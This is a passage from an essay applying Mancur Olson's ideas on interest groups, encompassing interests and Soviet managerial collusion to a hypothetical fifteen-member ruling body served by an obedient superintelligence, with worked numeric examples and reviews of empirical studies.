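The first equation implies that a state a hundred years older than another has about 46 per cent more restrictions. The second implies that 10 per cent more restrictions lower a state's annual growth by about 0.37 percentage points, compared with average growth of about 2.4 per cent.

The first result gives some support to the idea that rules accumulate with age, but population may explain part of it. McLaughlin and Wong cite earlier research showing that more populous states have more regulation, and New York and Pennsylvania are both older and more populous than Wyoming and the Dakotas. McLaughlin and Wong control for population around the time of statehood, not today's population.

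The second result is less secure. It assumes that age affects growth only through sclerosis, but the equations don't control for initial income, so catch-up growth could also explain the result. McLaughlin and Wong checked whether age was a proxy for region by replacing it with latitude and longitude. The effect disappeared, which suggests that it was not.

Age is also a weak predictor of restrictions. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of a predictor's strength, is 4.46, and economists generally want at least 10. A test designed for weak predictors still finds that restrictions harm growth, but 10 per cent more restrictions could reduce annual growth by anywhere from 0.13 to 1.17 percentage points. The growth figures cover one year for 19 states and two years for another 29, which is very little for a theory about change over generations.

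The direct comparison, without the first step, showed no significant relation between restrictions and growth. McLaughlin and Wong's earlier draft, *Estimating the Cost of Regulatory Accumulation*, had found one in the direct comparison using personal income in 46 states. Because the result depends so much on the choice of data, it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Other researchers disagree widely about how much accumulated rules harm the economy. John Dawson and John Seater estimated that the American economy would have grown 2.2 percentage points faster each year if the federal rulebook had stayed at its 1949 length. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018) compared industries and found no significant relation between federal regulation and an industry's output. In some versions of their test, more heavily regulated industries had more entrepreneurship.

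### How long premodern states lasted

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues asked instead whether a state becomes more likely to end as it gets older. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), they studied 324 premodern states with survival analysis, which researchers commonly use to study the risk of death in ageing people.

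Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rose with age for about two centuries and then levelled off. A second database of 291 societies gave a similar result. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), an earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference, so an empire in its 150th year was as likely to end that year as one in its tenth.

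The pattern would fit Olson's theory, and the levelling off resembles what happens to the number of interest groups when some of them dissolve every decade. But Scheffer and colleagues did not measure interest groups, and they present the result as a reason to look for mechanisms. Resilience lists several possible mechanisms, including growing inequality, environmental damage, conflict between elites and disease in crowded towns.

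The end of a state is also a poor measure of sclerosis. Scheffer and colleagues counted anything from a new ruling elite to a complete collapse as an end, but a coup can replace a dynasty while leaving every guild in place. A rigid state might also survive for centuries if, like the commanding body, it faced no attackers.

### Applying the results to a body without rivals

The growth tests compare places that had neighbours, and an American state that protects its old firms too much can lose workers and investors to the next state. This movement makes sclerosis look more harmful to growth than it is, because the state loses the income of everyone who leaves, while the country as a whole loses much less. It also restrains the coalitions, since a privilege is worth less when customers can leave.

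People under the commanding body have no other country to move to. Its coalitions might do less harm than the American figures suggest, because no departures inflate the total, or more, because the threat of departure doesn't restrain them. The tests can't determine which. It would be a mistake to project a figure such as 0.37 points a year over three centuries, particularly when the oldest state in McLaughlin and Wong's data was 236 years old.

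The evidence on how groups form carries over somewhat better. People organise to gain at one another's expense whether or not there is a foreign competitor, and the direct tests suggest that wealth, and perhaps long stability, makes this easier. The people under the body would have both. It is less certain that organising would win them privileges, because the groups in the OECD studies mostly dealt with governments that had to win elections.

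The damage would also be harder to see. Olson could compare Britain's weak postwar growth with the much faster growth of Germany and Japan. The commanding body would have only the superintelligence's estimate of the damage, and a member who wanted to keep the privileges could dismiss that estimate much more easily than the example of a richer neighboring country.

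## Whether rulers who own everything would tolerate waste

Olson himself gave the best reason to doubt that the commanding body would grow rigid. As a student he read about a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government because the king owns the country and repairs it as a householder repairs bad wiring. The remark offended his democratic convictions, but he couldn't deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property productive.

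In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he answered that the villager was half right. An owner gets poorer when his country does, so the owner, unlike a small lobby, has a motive to prevent waste. If that is true of a king, it should be even more true of fifteen people who own everything a superintelligence runs.

### The bandit who stays

Olson got his main idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including a large force led by White Wolf. Most people in the territory apparently preferred Feng to the bandits, although he took from them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

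A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. Villagers who expect to lose the whole harvest plant very little, and soon there is hardly anything to steal. A bandit who holds the territory and keeps other thieves out, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, does better by taking part of every harvest. His victims then have a reason to plant, save and build, and over the years he collects more than he could by plunder. He also gains by preventing murder and providing public goods, such as order and flood defences, which benefit everyone in an area. Olson thinks he is less like a wolf than like a rancher who waters his cattle.

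The stationary bandit has an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole so large that he bears much of any loss he causes. The fifth of Olson's nine implications applies the same idea to organisations. A union that covers most of a country's workers can't shift the losses from its privileges onto others as easily as a lobby with 1 per cent of the country's income can.

But the stationary bandit also wants as much as he can get. He raises taxes until a further rise would discourage so much work that he would collect less. Olson writes that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain taxed all they could. An encompassing interest gives a ruler a reason to avoid pointless damage, but he may still take a great deal.

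### How large a stake is large enough

Olson's reciprocal rule gives the point at which a ruler stops. Let *s* be the share of total income that he receives from all sources, and let *L* be the amount by which total income falls when he takes one more unit for himself. He gains 1 and bears *s* × *L* of the loss, so he stops when

*L* = 1 / *s*.

In Olson's example the ruler receives one third of any change in the country's income. He keeps taking until the last unit he takes reduces that income by 3, because his share of the loss is then 1 and he breaks even. Likewise, he spends on public goods until the last unit he spends adds 3 to the country's income, of which he receives 1. He won't build a road that costs 1 and adds 2, even though the country would gain from it, because he would get back only two thirds of what he spent.

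A ruling majority is more careful, because its members also earn a living. Suppose a majority taxes at the autocrat's rate of one third and earns a third of the country's income in the market. The last dollar it collects costs the country three dollars. Of those three, the majority loses one in tax revenue and another in earnings, so it would gain by taxing less. In another of Olson's examples, a majority earns three fifths of the national income and transfers a further fifth to itself. It stops raising taxes when the last dollar collected costs the country only $1.25.

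McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a majority with market earnings always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. They also found that a majority with a large enough share of market earnings redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods. They call such a majority's interest "super-encompassing".

The mathematics is fairly short. McGuire (2015), in *Invesment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, has the autocrat choose a tax rate *t* and an amount of public goods *G* to maximise

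*t* × *Y* − *G*,

where *Y* is total income. The lecture notes *Public production goods and excess tax burden* split income into two parts, which can be written as

*Y* = *r* × *X*.

Here *X* is what the country could produce with its public goods if taxes discouraged nobody, and *r* is the fraction of *X* that the country actually produces. With no tax, *r* is 1, and it falls as *t* rises.

A ruling group that earns a share *F* of market income keeps *F* × (1 − *t*) of total income after tax, and it also controls the tax revenue. It therefore maximises

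[*F* × (1 − *t*) + *t*] × *Y* − *G*.

The expression in square brackets is the group's stake *s*. For an autocrat who earns nothing in the market, *F* is 0 and the stake is the tax rate. If the group earns everything, *F* is 1 and the stake is 1 at any tax rate. A tax would then only take the group's money and give it back to the group, shrinking the total in the process.

The rulers can stop taking well before they own everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of tax destroys 1.5 per cent of potential output. An autocrat would then choose Olson's rate of one third. Leaving aside whatever tax the public goods require, rulers with larger market earnings would choose these rates:

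| Rulers' share of market income | Tax they levy for themselves | Output as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 28 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 21 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 12 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 40 per cent or more | 0 | 100 per cent |

If the commanding body owns the farms, factories and mines that the superintelligence runs, its share of income is close to 100 per cent. It should then want every reform that adds more to income than it costs, and should abolish any privilege that wastes output. The weaver in the distant province may gain nothing from this, since rulers who own everything have no need to tax her.

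Real-world evidence comparing majorities with autocrats is not encouraging. Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle* compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones had larger public sectors. For a country of average wealth, it estimated public spending at about 24.5 per cent of national income under a complete autocracy and 37.5 per cent under a complete democracy. The comparison is imperfect because public budgets include schools and pensions that voters want, and can omit what an autocrat confiscates. Olson had also warned that democracies dominated by narrow interests might redistribute more than dictatorships.

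For the commanding body, a bigger difficulty is that the model treats the rulers as one person. McGuire acknowledges that he leaves out conflicts and compromises within the government.

### Fifteen palaces

Suppose the fifteen members have equal shares in everything the body owns. Each sponsors a project, say a palace in his home province, that is worth 1 unit to him and costs the body 5. He bears a fifteenth of the cost, which is a third of a unit, so he gains two thirds of a unit. The other fourteen lose a third of a unit each. If all fifteen palaces go ahead, the body spends 75 units on things worth 15, and each member pays 5 units for a palace worth 1 to him.

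The body as a whole has a stake of 1 and would never build any of these projects. But each sponsor has a stake of one fifteenth, so by the reciprocal rule he would favour his own project until it cost fifteen times what it was worth to him. Joint ownership of everything therefore gives the members an encompassing interest only when they decide as a single owner.

*The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) sets out the general model of such spending, in which each project benefits one district and all districts share the cost. Each representative counts the whole benefit to his district but only its share of the cost, so he wants a larger project than would be best for the country as a whole. Adding districts makes this worse because each one's share of the cost is smaller.

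The members still need some way to approve the palaces. Rasch and Sørensen (1986), in *Organizational Behavior and Economic Growth*, point out that such projects fail if a majority must approve them one at a time. Each palace would lose fourteen to one. Rasch and Sørensen suggest two ways around this: trading votes and handing decisions to small committees.

Vote-trading would not be enough to get these palaces built. If eight members vote for one another's projects, the body spends 40 units, and each of the eight pays about 2.7 for something worth 1 to him. Eight members can profit together only from projects that cost less than 1.875 units each. A committee of two could profit from the palaces, since each member would pay two thirds of a unit for a benefit of 1, and a committee of three would break even.

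The full waste therefore requires rules that let one or two members spend everyone's money. A custom of not questioning what a colleague orders in his own field would allow this, and it might appeal to fifteen people who have to work together for twenty years.

*A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (Weingast 1979) offers a reason why legislators might prefer a rule that funds every member's project to one that funds only the winning coalition's. In the model, however, each project is worth more than it costs, which is not true of the palaces. If chance decided which eight members got a palace, a member would expect to lose about 2.1 units, compared with 4 if everyone got one. Members who thought about it in advance would therefore reject a rule that gave everyone a palace.

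### Whether fifteen people could agree to stop

Fifteen people have a good chance of stopping the palaces by agreement, because each can cooperate on condition that the others do, like the families in Olson's small bands. Suppose they agree to sponsor no more palaces, and that if anyone breaks the agreement, each member goes back to sponsoring one a year. A member who breaks it gains two thirds of a unit once and then loses 4 units in every later year. This would tempt him only if he valued each year at less than a seventh of the year before, and hardly anyone is that impatient.

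The superintelligence makes such an agreement easier to keep because it can tell any member what his colleagues' projects will cost, as long as the rules allow him to ask.

But vetoes could defeat the agreement, especially if the palaces already exist. If each palace needs 5 units of upkeep a year, closing all fifteen would leave each member 4 units a year better off. If nobody can close a palace without its sponsor's consent, however, a member who alone refuses would gain about 4.7 units a year from the other fourteen closures, while the others would gain about 3.7 each, so each member would prefer to be the one who refuses.

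Four members could profit by closing only their own palaces, because each would save a third of a unit more than he gave up. None of the other eleven would then gain by joining them, since closing one more palace costs its sponsor 1 unit and saves him only a third of a unit. The reform could stop there, with eleven palaces still open. Rasch and Sørensen describe a similar game, Chicken, between encompassing organisations. Each prefers to act for the common good if few others will, and to take advantage of the others if many will, so theory alone can't predict who gives way. An all-or-nothing offer would solve the problem if members believed it, but to punish one holdout, the other fourteen would have to turn down 3.7 units each.

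Turnover is another weakness, because a member in his last year has no later years in which the others can punish him. With twenty-year terms, three members leave every four years, so the direct damage might be only one palace in most years. The newcomers could do more harm, because they never made the promise and may think they deserve palaces like the ones their colleagues have from before the agreement.

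Secrecy would also make the agreement harder to enforce. If a member is allowed to give private orders in his own field, the superintelligence will keep them private, and the others may see only that the total has risen. The body could require every order to be public, but members could reasonably object that medical or police matters need privacy.

The members also have no way to bind the next fifteen. In Olson's account, nobody can enforce an autocrat's promise, because an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge. The fifteen can issue a standing order against palaces, but eight of their successors can cancel it. The eight would not cancel it to build eight palaces at 5 units each, since they would all lose. They might cancel it for eight projects that cost 1.5 each, because each of them would then pay 0.8 for a benefit of 1, while the seven left out would pay 0.8 for nothing. So an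 agreement would probably stop the most extravagant projects but allow some that cost more than they are worth, though less than twice as much.

### Encompassing organisations in Sweden and Norway

Scandinavia offers some evidence on whether a broad organisation can control its own parts. By Olson's theory, Sweden should have been in decline long before 1970, because it had avoided war and revolution and had many strong interest groups. Instead it grew fast. According to Econlib, Olson answered that the Swedish groups were encompassing and so took account of the harm their demands did to the country.

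Gustafsson (1986), in *Rise and Decline of Nations*, argues that much of Sweden's economic growth came before the union cooperation that was supposed to explain it. The economy grew by 2.5 per cent a year from 1890 to 1907 and by 2.6 per cent from 1930 to 1951. But LO, the main federation of manual workers' unions, only began to acquire the authority to make policy for all its members around the Second World War, and its common wage policy developed in the 1950s. Relations between unions and employers were often hostile until an agreement in 1938.

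Between 1970 and 1983, LO grew from 1.54 million members to 2.16 million, and the white-collar federations grew even faster. Yet average economic growth fell from about 3.8 per cent a year between 1963 and 1973 to about 1.5 per cent afterwards. This second period is weaker evidence against Olson because, as Gustafsson himself notes, growth slowed after 1970 in nearly all the countries Olson had studied, and the Swedish employers' association became less representative while the unions grew. Gustafsson gives more of the credit for the good years to strong party government.

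Olson (1986), in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, replied that how encompassing an organisation is depends on its share of the country's earning capacity, not its number of members. But he admitted that when he wrote his book, he had not fully understood whether encompassing organisations would stay that way.

He had come to think that their branches would undermine them. Suppose one federation represents every worker in a country, and the car industry has an exceptionally profitable year. The federation should want equal pay for equal skill, so that workers move into car making until another worker would produce no more there than elsewhere. The car workers' branch should want higher pay for its own members, which discourages firms from hiring newcomers. Its members get all of the higher pay and bear only a small part of the resulting national loss. Even if a law stopped the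 branch from leaving the federation, it could still lobby inside it. The federation's leaders need the branches' support to win office, and a branch can ask for favours in return.

Olson's example is the Swedish government's bailout of the shipyards, which was not in the interest of Swedish workers as a whole. LO supported it anyway, presumably because its shipbuilding unions wanted it. Olson heard this from the economist Assar Lindbeck in conversation, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. The reply also makes the theory harder to test. Unless someone measures in advance how well a federation controls its branches, a defender of the theory can attribute Sweden's good years to breadth and the bad years to disobedient branches.

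The branch argument also applies to the commanding body. A member who owes his seat to a profession or a province is in much the same position as a federation leader who needs a branch's votes.

Olson thought that large political parties held together better than large interest groups. Car makers who left a big party to found their own could not win a presidential election, and every wing of a party suffers when the party loses one. The body lacks this discipline because its fifteen members can't lose power together, though a single member may lose his seat.

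Norway's experience is a little more hopeful. It had about 230 organisations of workers and professionals, three quarters of them attached to one of three large federations. Rasch and Sørensen thought this left plenty of room for conflict, so they put more weight on procedure. Interest groups sat with officials on many public committees, often with broad representation, and the government seldom acted on a committee's proposal unless the members had agreed or compromised. A group that openly asked for a privilege at everyone else's expense could expect to be refused.

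The same rule would stop new palaces in the commanding body, because the other fourteen members would object. But if closing a palace also required unanimity, the rule would protect every palace already built. Rasch and Sørensen also doubt that size is a safeguard in itself. In their mathematical model, larger organisations put more effort both into growing the economy and into taking a larger share of it. When an organisation has a fixed amount of effort to divide between the two, greater size could shift effort towards either one.

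### How far ahead the members look

An encompassing interest also depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who expects to last one more year gains by seizing any property that would yield less in tax over that year than it is worth. He also gains by refusing to pay his debts and by printing money. In the extreme case he behaves like a roving bandit again. Olson therefore thinks subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". Dynasties can also help, because a king who cares about his heir will look further ahead, though the king's son is very unlikely to be the ablest person for the job.

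Olson adds that fast growth under a capable dictator lasts for only one or two rulers, partly because nobody can be sure what will follow. In the imagined case, the commanding body's rules and records survive every change of members, so it avoids some of this uncertainty.

But the body outlasts its members by centuries. Suppose the superintelligence proposes a sea wall that costs 100 units now and saves 4 units a year forever. The wall pays for itself in twenty-five years, a short time for an institution that will last three hundred. But a newly appointed member with a twenty-year term would see only 80 units of savings before leaving. If the members care only about their own time in office, they will reject the wall unanimously. With appointments spread evenly, about half the members have less than ten years left to serve, so the body would struggle to approve anything that took longer than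 that to pay back.

If members could sell their seats or leave them to their children, they would have more reason to care about the long term. A buyer would pay less for a share in a domain with crumbling sea walls, just as investors pay less for a neglected company, so even a member about to retire would lose money by voting against repairs. The drawback is that members would also resist any reform that made their seats less valuable.

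The superintelligence might also keep the members alive for centuries. They would then build the sea wall, and they could more easily keep an agreement against palaces, because nobody would be near death and the members who made the agreement would still be in office.

However, long lives could make old privileges much harder to remove. A member who serves a twenty-year term is replaced by someone who may not care much about his predecessor's palace, while a member who lives for three hundred years can defend the same palace that whole time. Longer lives would probably reduce the waste that comes from neglecting the future but make sclerosis worse.

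### What is left to compete for

The stationary bandit looks after his subjects because he lives on what they produce. In McGuire's model,

*Y* = *L*^α × *G*^(1 − α),

where *L* is the amount of work people do and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much their work matters. A ruler who taxes too heavily loses some of *L*, and his own income falls.

If the superintelligence and its machines do all the work, α is in effect zero. Other people's idleness then can't hurt the rulers, and schools and clinics no longer add to their income. The rulers might still provide both out of kindness or for their own families. But the self-interest that led Olson's bandit to protect his subjects would now lead the rulers to protect only the machines. Even if the encompassing interest works perfectly, it keeps production efficient but gives the rulers no reason to care how other people live.

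Many familiar rents would also lose their value, so the members and their friends would be left to compete for things the superintelligence can't make more of, such as seats and coastline.

A veto might even become more valuable as the superintelligence improves. Suppose a reform needs the consent of the provincial governors and is worth 10 units to everyone else. The governors can demand at most 10 units for their consent. If the superintelligence devises a better plan worth 1,000, they can demand up to 1,000. Both sides would still gain from a deal, but they would have more to quarrel over, and a long quarrel would delay a much more valuable reform.

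Status is harder to share because one person can rise in rank only if another falls. The same is true of control over doctrine. Suppose a council of scholars has the sole right to interpret the body's founding charter and to decide what schools teach about it. More output can't give a second council that sole right too, and any reform that affects the charter threatens the first council.

Olson thought that most of what autocrats cost their countries came from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger domains, and only a small part from palaces and luxuries. His example was the Soviet Union, where satisfying the dictators took a large share of output. A body with no rival needs no army for foreign wars and has no neighbour to impress. It might therefore waste much less than the Soviet Union did, even if all fifteen members spent freely to compete for rank.

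Vast wealth nevertheless gives rulers less reason to avoid waste. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. On that assumption, losing 5 units lowers a member's satisfaction by about 0.05 if his income is 100, but by only 0.000005 if his income is a million. A privilege that costs him 5 units and adds 0.01 to his satisfaction is therefore a bad bargain for the poorer member and a very good one for the richer.

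The argument is weaker when waste grows along with wealth. On the same assumption, losing a tenth of one's income hurts as much at an income of a million as at 100. Wealthy members would tolerate such waste only if they already had nearly everything they could use. McGuire assumes instead that an autocrat's wants are unlimited, and a member who wanted to reshape mountain ranges would notice the missing tenth.

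But rulers with rivals also need income to stay safe, and the commanding body doesn't. If its output fell by a tenth, its fifteen members would have somewhat less of what they already had in abundance. If a reform would double their output but move one member from third in rank to ninth, he may well vote against it, because the eight members above him would also be twice as rich.

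## How subordinates collude under a single command

The commanding body could forbid every guild, union and lobby in its domain. The Soviet Union did roughly that, and Olson thought its economy grew rigid anyway because the officials who ran it learned to act together against their superiors. Soviet-type economies are therefore the closest real example of sclerosis without free interest groups. They depended on human subordinates for nearly everything, and an obedient superintelligence would change that dependence more than any other part of the arrangement.

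### Early success and later decline

Murrell and Olson (1991), in *The Devolution of Centrally Planned Economies*, compared planned economies with market economies after the Second World War. Poorer countries have more potential for catch-up growth, so Murrell and Olson estimated that potential and judged the planned economies against it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries with half the leader's income usually grow by 4 per cent a year and countries with nine tenths of it by 2.5 per cent. If a planned economy at half the leader's income and a market economy at nine tenths both grow by 3 per cent, the planned economy has done worse, because it has grown one percentage point more slowly than countries at its income level usually do.

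Murrell and Olson found that the planned economies did relatively well in the early postwar period but deteriorated over time compared with the market economies. This partly answers the objection to Olson's other growth tests that a slowdown may only mean that little is left to copy, because the Soviet Union still had plenty to copy when it slowed. In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002), the economic historian Mark Harrison writes that the Soviet Union was slowly catching up with the advanced capitalist countries until the mid-1970s, but had no prospect of overtaking them after that.

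A missed opportunity can have many causes, however. Planners may be better at building steelworks than at making good shoes. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had argued decades earlier that central planning must fail whoever runs it, because without private trade there are no meaningful prices to show what anything is worth. But a defect present from the start doesn't easily explain why the planned economies did well at first and badly later.

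Murrell and Olson explain both periods. A dictator has an encompassing interest in his domain, so at first he pushes it to grow quickly. Over time, groups of his subordinates overcome the difficulties of collective action and collude, mainly by restricting the information that reaches the centre. Murrell and Olson conclude that the resulting sclerosis was even worse than in market economies.

### How managers learned to hide what they could do

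Olson described the process in a short Project Syndicate article, *The Causes of Post-Communist Economic Decline*. After the war, Stalin controlled the Soviet Union so completely that he had an owner's interest in its output, which paid for his army and his influence abroad. His planners couldn't supervise most of what factory managers did, but they could compare each manager's output with his resources. They rewarded managers who did well by this measure and punished those who did badly.

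Comparing managers' output can work even when every manager would like to lie. Suppose two cement works have identical kilns. If one delivers 100 and the other 80, the ministry knows that the second manager is either idle or hiding something. But if both deliver 80 and report that the kilns can produce no more, the ministry has no higher figure to compare theirs with.

The two managers will keep quiet if each expects to keep his post long enough. Suppose a manager who delivers 100 this year earns a bonus worth 3 to him after allowing for the extra work. The ministry then demands 100 from both works every year, which leaves each manager worse off by 2 a year from next year on. He does better to hide his capacity if he values each year at more than 60 per cent of the year before. A manager who has an even chance of losing his post before next year can't value next year that highly, so he takes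 the bonus and exposes his rival.

Soviet managers' jobs did become safer. Harrison recounts that Khrushchev dismantled mass forced labour and repealed the harsh laws against petty indiscipline, and that Brezhnev then gave managers more job security and made senior officials much less likely to be dismissed for poor results. In the cement example, safer jobs alone would turn rivals into partners. Olson also thought that the decline began when terror subsided.

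Collusion took years to spread through an industry or a district, because managers who plot against a ministry can't collect dues or sign a contract, and one ambitious newcomer can ruin the scheme for everyone. Two cement works can collude more easily than two hundred, so the smallest groups presumably learned to collude first.

Once managers controlled what the centre believed, they could keep some of the resources for themselves. Soviet enterprises systematically employed more workers than they needed. They also altered their products to earn more for the same effort, and planners often couldn't tell. A ministry that doesn't know what its kilns can produce can't judge whether it needs another, so it relies on the manager asking for one. According to Project Syndicate, by the last years of communism the enterprise bureaucracies were guiding almost all investment to suit themselves.

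Soviet leaders had tried to guard against this. Padgett (2012), in *The Politics of Communist Economic Reform*, describes two hierarchies, one of ministries and factories and one of Communist Party branches. Party members in each plant reported on its performance separately from its managers, partly to discourage lying. But provincial party secretaries were responsible for the performance of enterprises in their regions and helped appoint the managers. A secretary therefore had good reason not to question an easy target, because meeting it made him look good too.

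That may be why the sclerosis was worse than in market economies. Importers and new firms can undercut a cement cartel there, and journalists can expose it. In the Soviet Union, nearly everyone who knew how much the kilns could produce either benefited from the low figure or reported to someone who did. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, since managers who colluded successfully had good reason not to write it down.

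### Harrison's dictator and producer

Harrison explains the end of the Soviet economy differently. Income per head was still growing slowly in 1989, then fell by a third in four years. He notes that theories of rent-seeking usually explain slow growth, not sudden collapse. He cites one exception, a theory in which a shock lets rent-seekers take over an economy whose property is poorly defended, but he doubts that it explains why an apparently stable regime would suddenly stop defending its property.

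His own model has only two players. The dictator decides whether to monitor output. Monitoring is costly, but it prevents theft and lets him reward hard work and punish shirking. The producer then decides whether to work hard. If nobody monitors her, she will always do better by shirking and stealing. If the dictator does monitor, both of them gain from hard work when he can set a reward such that

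cost of effort − punishment < reward < extra output + theft prevented − cost of monitoring.

Below the lower limit the producer would rather shirk and take the punishment. Above the upper limit the dictator would rather give up monitoring and let her steal. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Early | Later | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output from hard work | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Theft prevented | 4 | 4 | 4 |
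| Cost of monitoring | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Cost of effort to the producer | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Punishment for shirking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward must be more than | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reward must be less than | 11 | 8 | 6 |

In the early years almost any reward satisfies both the dictator and the producer, but eventually none does. The dictator then stops monitoring, the producer stops working hard, and output falls sharply. A command economy can therefore be stable for decades and then collapse without anyone planning it.

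Harrison gives several reasons why the costs rose. Products became more varied and harder to measure. Non-military services, whose real output nobody properly measured, grew from a sixth of employment before the war to a third in the 1980s. Workers also became more skilled, so the dictator lost more by punishing them with dismissal or prison.

He has only indirect evidence that monitoring itself cost more. Officially, administrators remained about 2 per cent of public employees. But Communist Party membership rose from under 1 per cent of adults in the early 1920s to 9 per cent in the late 1980s, and one of the party's jobs was to check on managers. Membership is a rough measure of monitoring, since people may also have joined to help their careers.

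The system lasted longer than costs alone would have allowed because producers feared punishment. In the middle column, a reward of 6 is enough while the producer believes that she will be punished for shirking. If she stops believing it, she wants at least 8, and more if she hopes that a strike will end the monitoring and let her steal. The dictator can't profitably pay that much, so the system fails, although it was still worth running the day before. Harrison thinks something like this happened in the summer of 1989, when workers went on strike and the government made concessions instead of punishing them.

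Harrison is less certain about who gave way first. In *Are Command Economies Unstable?* (2003), he uses a simpler version of the model and concludes that the government gave up because monitoring was no longer worthwhile. The strikes were a signal, but they did not force the government to give up.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The two accounts overlap. Olson also thought that output fell after communism because the new governments couldn't extract as much from state enterprises as the dictators had. He attributed the further fall to the disappearance of the centre. But Harrison dates the start of the fall to 1990, more than a year before the Soviet Union was dissolved, which fits his own explanation better.

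Harrison says little about how managers learned to collude, because his model has a single producer who never needs to agree with anyone. He also leaves out self-interested officials, who in his view tore the state apart once the collapse had begun but didn't start it. Olson's account is mainly about those officials, and it may explain the long slowdown even if Harrison is right about the sudden collapse.

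The two explanations differ more clearly over the slowdown. If Olson is right, concealment should have been worst in industries with few enterprises and long-serving managers, even when the product was as simple as cement. If rising monitoring costs were to blame, performance should have worsened most in services and in industries whose products changed often. A historian could also use factory archives to compare what managers privately recorded about their capacity with what they told the ministry, and see whether supposed rivals began to understate it by similar amounts after Stalin's death.

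Eastern Europe offers another test, because its planned economies were about twenty years younger than the Soviet one. They should have slowed down later than the Soviet economy if collusion takes decades to develop, but at about the same time if new kinds of product made monitoring harder everywhere. A simultaneous slowdown wouldn't rule out Olson's explanation, though, since terror eased across the region in the same few years.

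The Soviet discipline campaign of 1983 is less useful as evidence. It increased effort for a few years, which Harrison takes as a sign that punishment could still work. But managers who had been hiding spare capacity could also have produced more when the pressure rose.

### Replacing the officials with a superintelligence

Now suppose an obedient superintelligence runs the cement works. It knows what the kilns can do because it operates them, and it has no reason to give a low figure. Its machines don't need a bonus to work hard, and they don't go on strike. In Harrison's inequality, the cost of effort falls to zero and the cost of monitoring almost to zero, so the dictator no longer has to find a reward that works. This removes the main cause of the Soviet failure in both accounts.

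Calculation would also stop being a bottleneck. Harrison mentions a Soviet systems analyst who predicted in the 1960s that, at the current rate, planning would employ the whole adult population by 1980. A superintelligence could do that work by itself. Mises's objection would still have some force, since the machine must learn what people want before it can plan for them. But it could learn a good deal by letting them choose and watching what they take.

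The rulers would also no longer need allies among the officials. In Padgett's account, a Communist leader who wanted reform had to win over provincial party secretaries, local party members, ministries or enterprises. If none of them saw any advantage in his plan, they outwardly agreed and then obstructed it. The commanding body would need only eight votes to issue an order, and the superintelligence would start carrying it out the same day.

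Some collusion among the body's subordinates could survive where a rule reserves work for people. Suppose physicians must approve every treatment, and they all take two days over a decision that needs four minutes. The superintelligence can easily detect this, but someone with the authority must ask it to look and then be willing to change the rule.

The body's members would still have to decide what the superintelligence may investigate. A provincial governor could ask his friends on the body for an order that keeps his accounts private, rather than having to hide his spare capacity as a Soviet manager did. The superintelligence would obey even if it could work out the figures in a moment.

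The wording of an order also limits what the body learns. If it asks for the cheapest way to supply the governors with their fixed shares of building material, it will get an excellent answer but won't learn how many more houses it could build without the fixed shares. The members could tell the superintelligence to volunteer such information, but that would be another standing order, which eight of them could cancel.

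The body might also restrict who can consult the superintelligence about public business, allowing only its own members, or only the member responsible for each field. The person best placed to ask about the physicians' rule might then be the member who owes his seat to the physicians.

According to Harrison, Soviet leaders concealed what monitoring and punishment cost them so that producers couldn't tell when a strike might succeed. The fifteen would have to hide things from one another as well as from the people below them.

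### If it obeys only collective decisions

Suppose the superintelligence responds only to orders that eight members have voted for, including orders to look something up. A member who wants to know what the physicians' rule costs must first persuade seven colleagues to vote for asking. He can't use the superintelligence to draft a private offer or to check on a rival.

Coalitions would then form much as they do on any committee. Fifteen people can form 6,435 majorities of eight. A member who has only conversation and his own judgement to go on will try a few of these, probably the ones that include his friends, and may never discover a better bargain with people he dislikes.

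A member of the body would find it hard to trade favours over time. If he votes for a colleague's claim to the coast today in return for help with a guild next year, the colleague may not keep his word. The two can avoid this risk by putting both favours into a single order, which the superintelligence will carry out as a whole, so large packages would probably become common. They would also be hard to undo, because a reformer who attacks one part may alarm everybody who benefits from the rest.

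All fifteen members can read the orders, but the seven who lost the vote can't find out what a package costs unless one of the majority joins them in asking. So a coalition of eight would have good reason to stay united on which questions to put to the superintelligence, even when its members disagreed about other things.

### If it also serves each member

If each member can also consult the superintelligence alone, he can quickly find out how much he loses from the physicians' rule, which should make the most wasteful bargains harder to pass. But he can also ask which seven colleagues would gain most from a deal with him and what to offer each of them, and the superintelligence can check all 6,435 possible majorities within minutes.

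Better advice might make coalitions less stable. Suppose the members are dividing 120 units a year and eight of them take 15 each. The seven who get nothing could offer one of the eight 22 to change sides and still have 14 each. With private advice, they would see this immediately. If coalitions broke up that easily, the body would suffer from constant upheaval in its bargains rather than sclerosis.

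But the member who receives the offer can also ask for advice, and he will learn that his new partners could replace him just as easily next year. If he thinks that far ahead, he may prefer 15 a year from people who also expect to stay together, as the legislators do in some of the stable arrangements that Baron and Bowen found.

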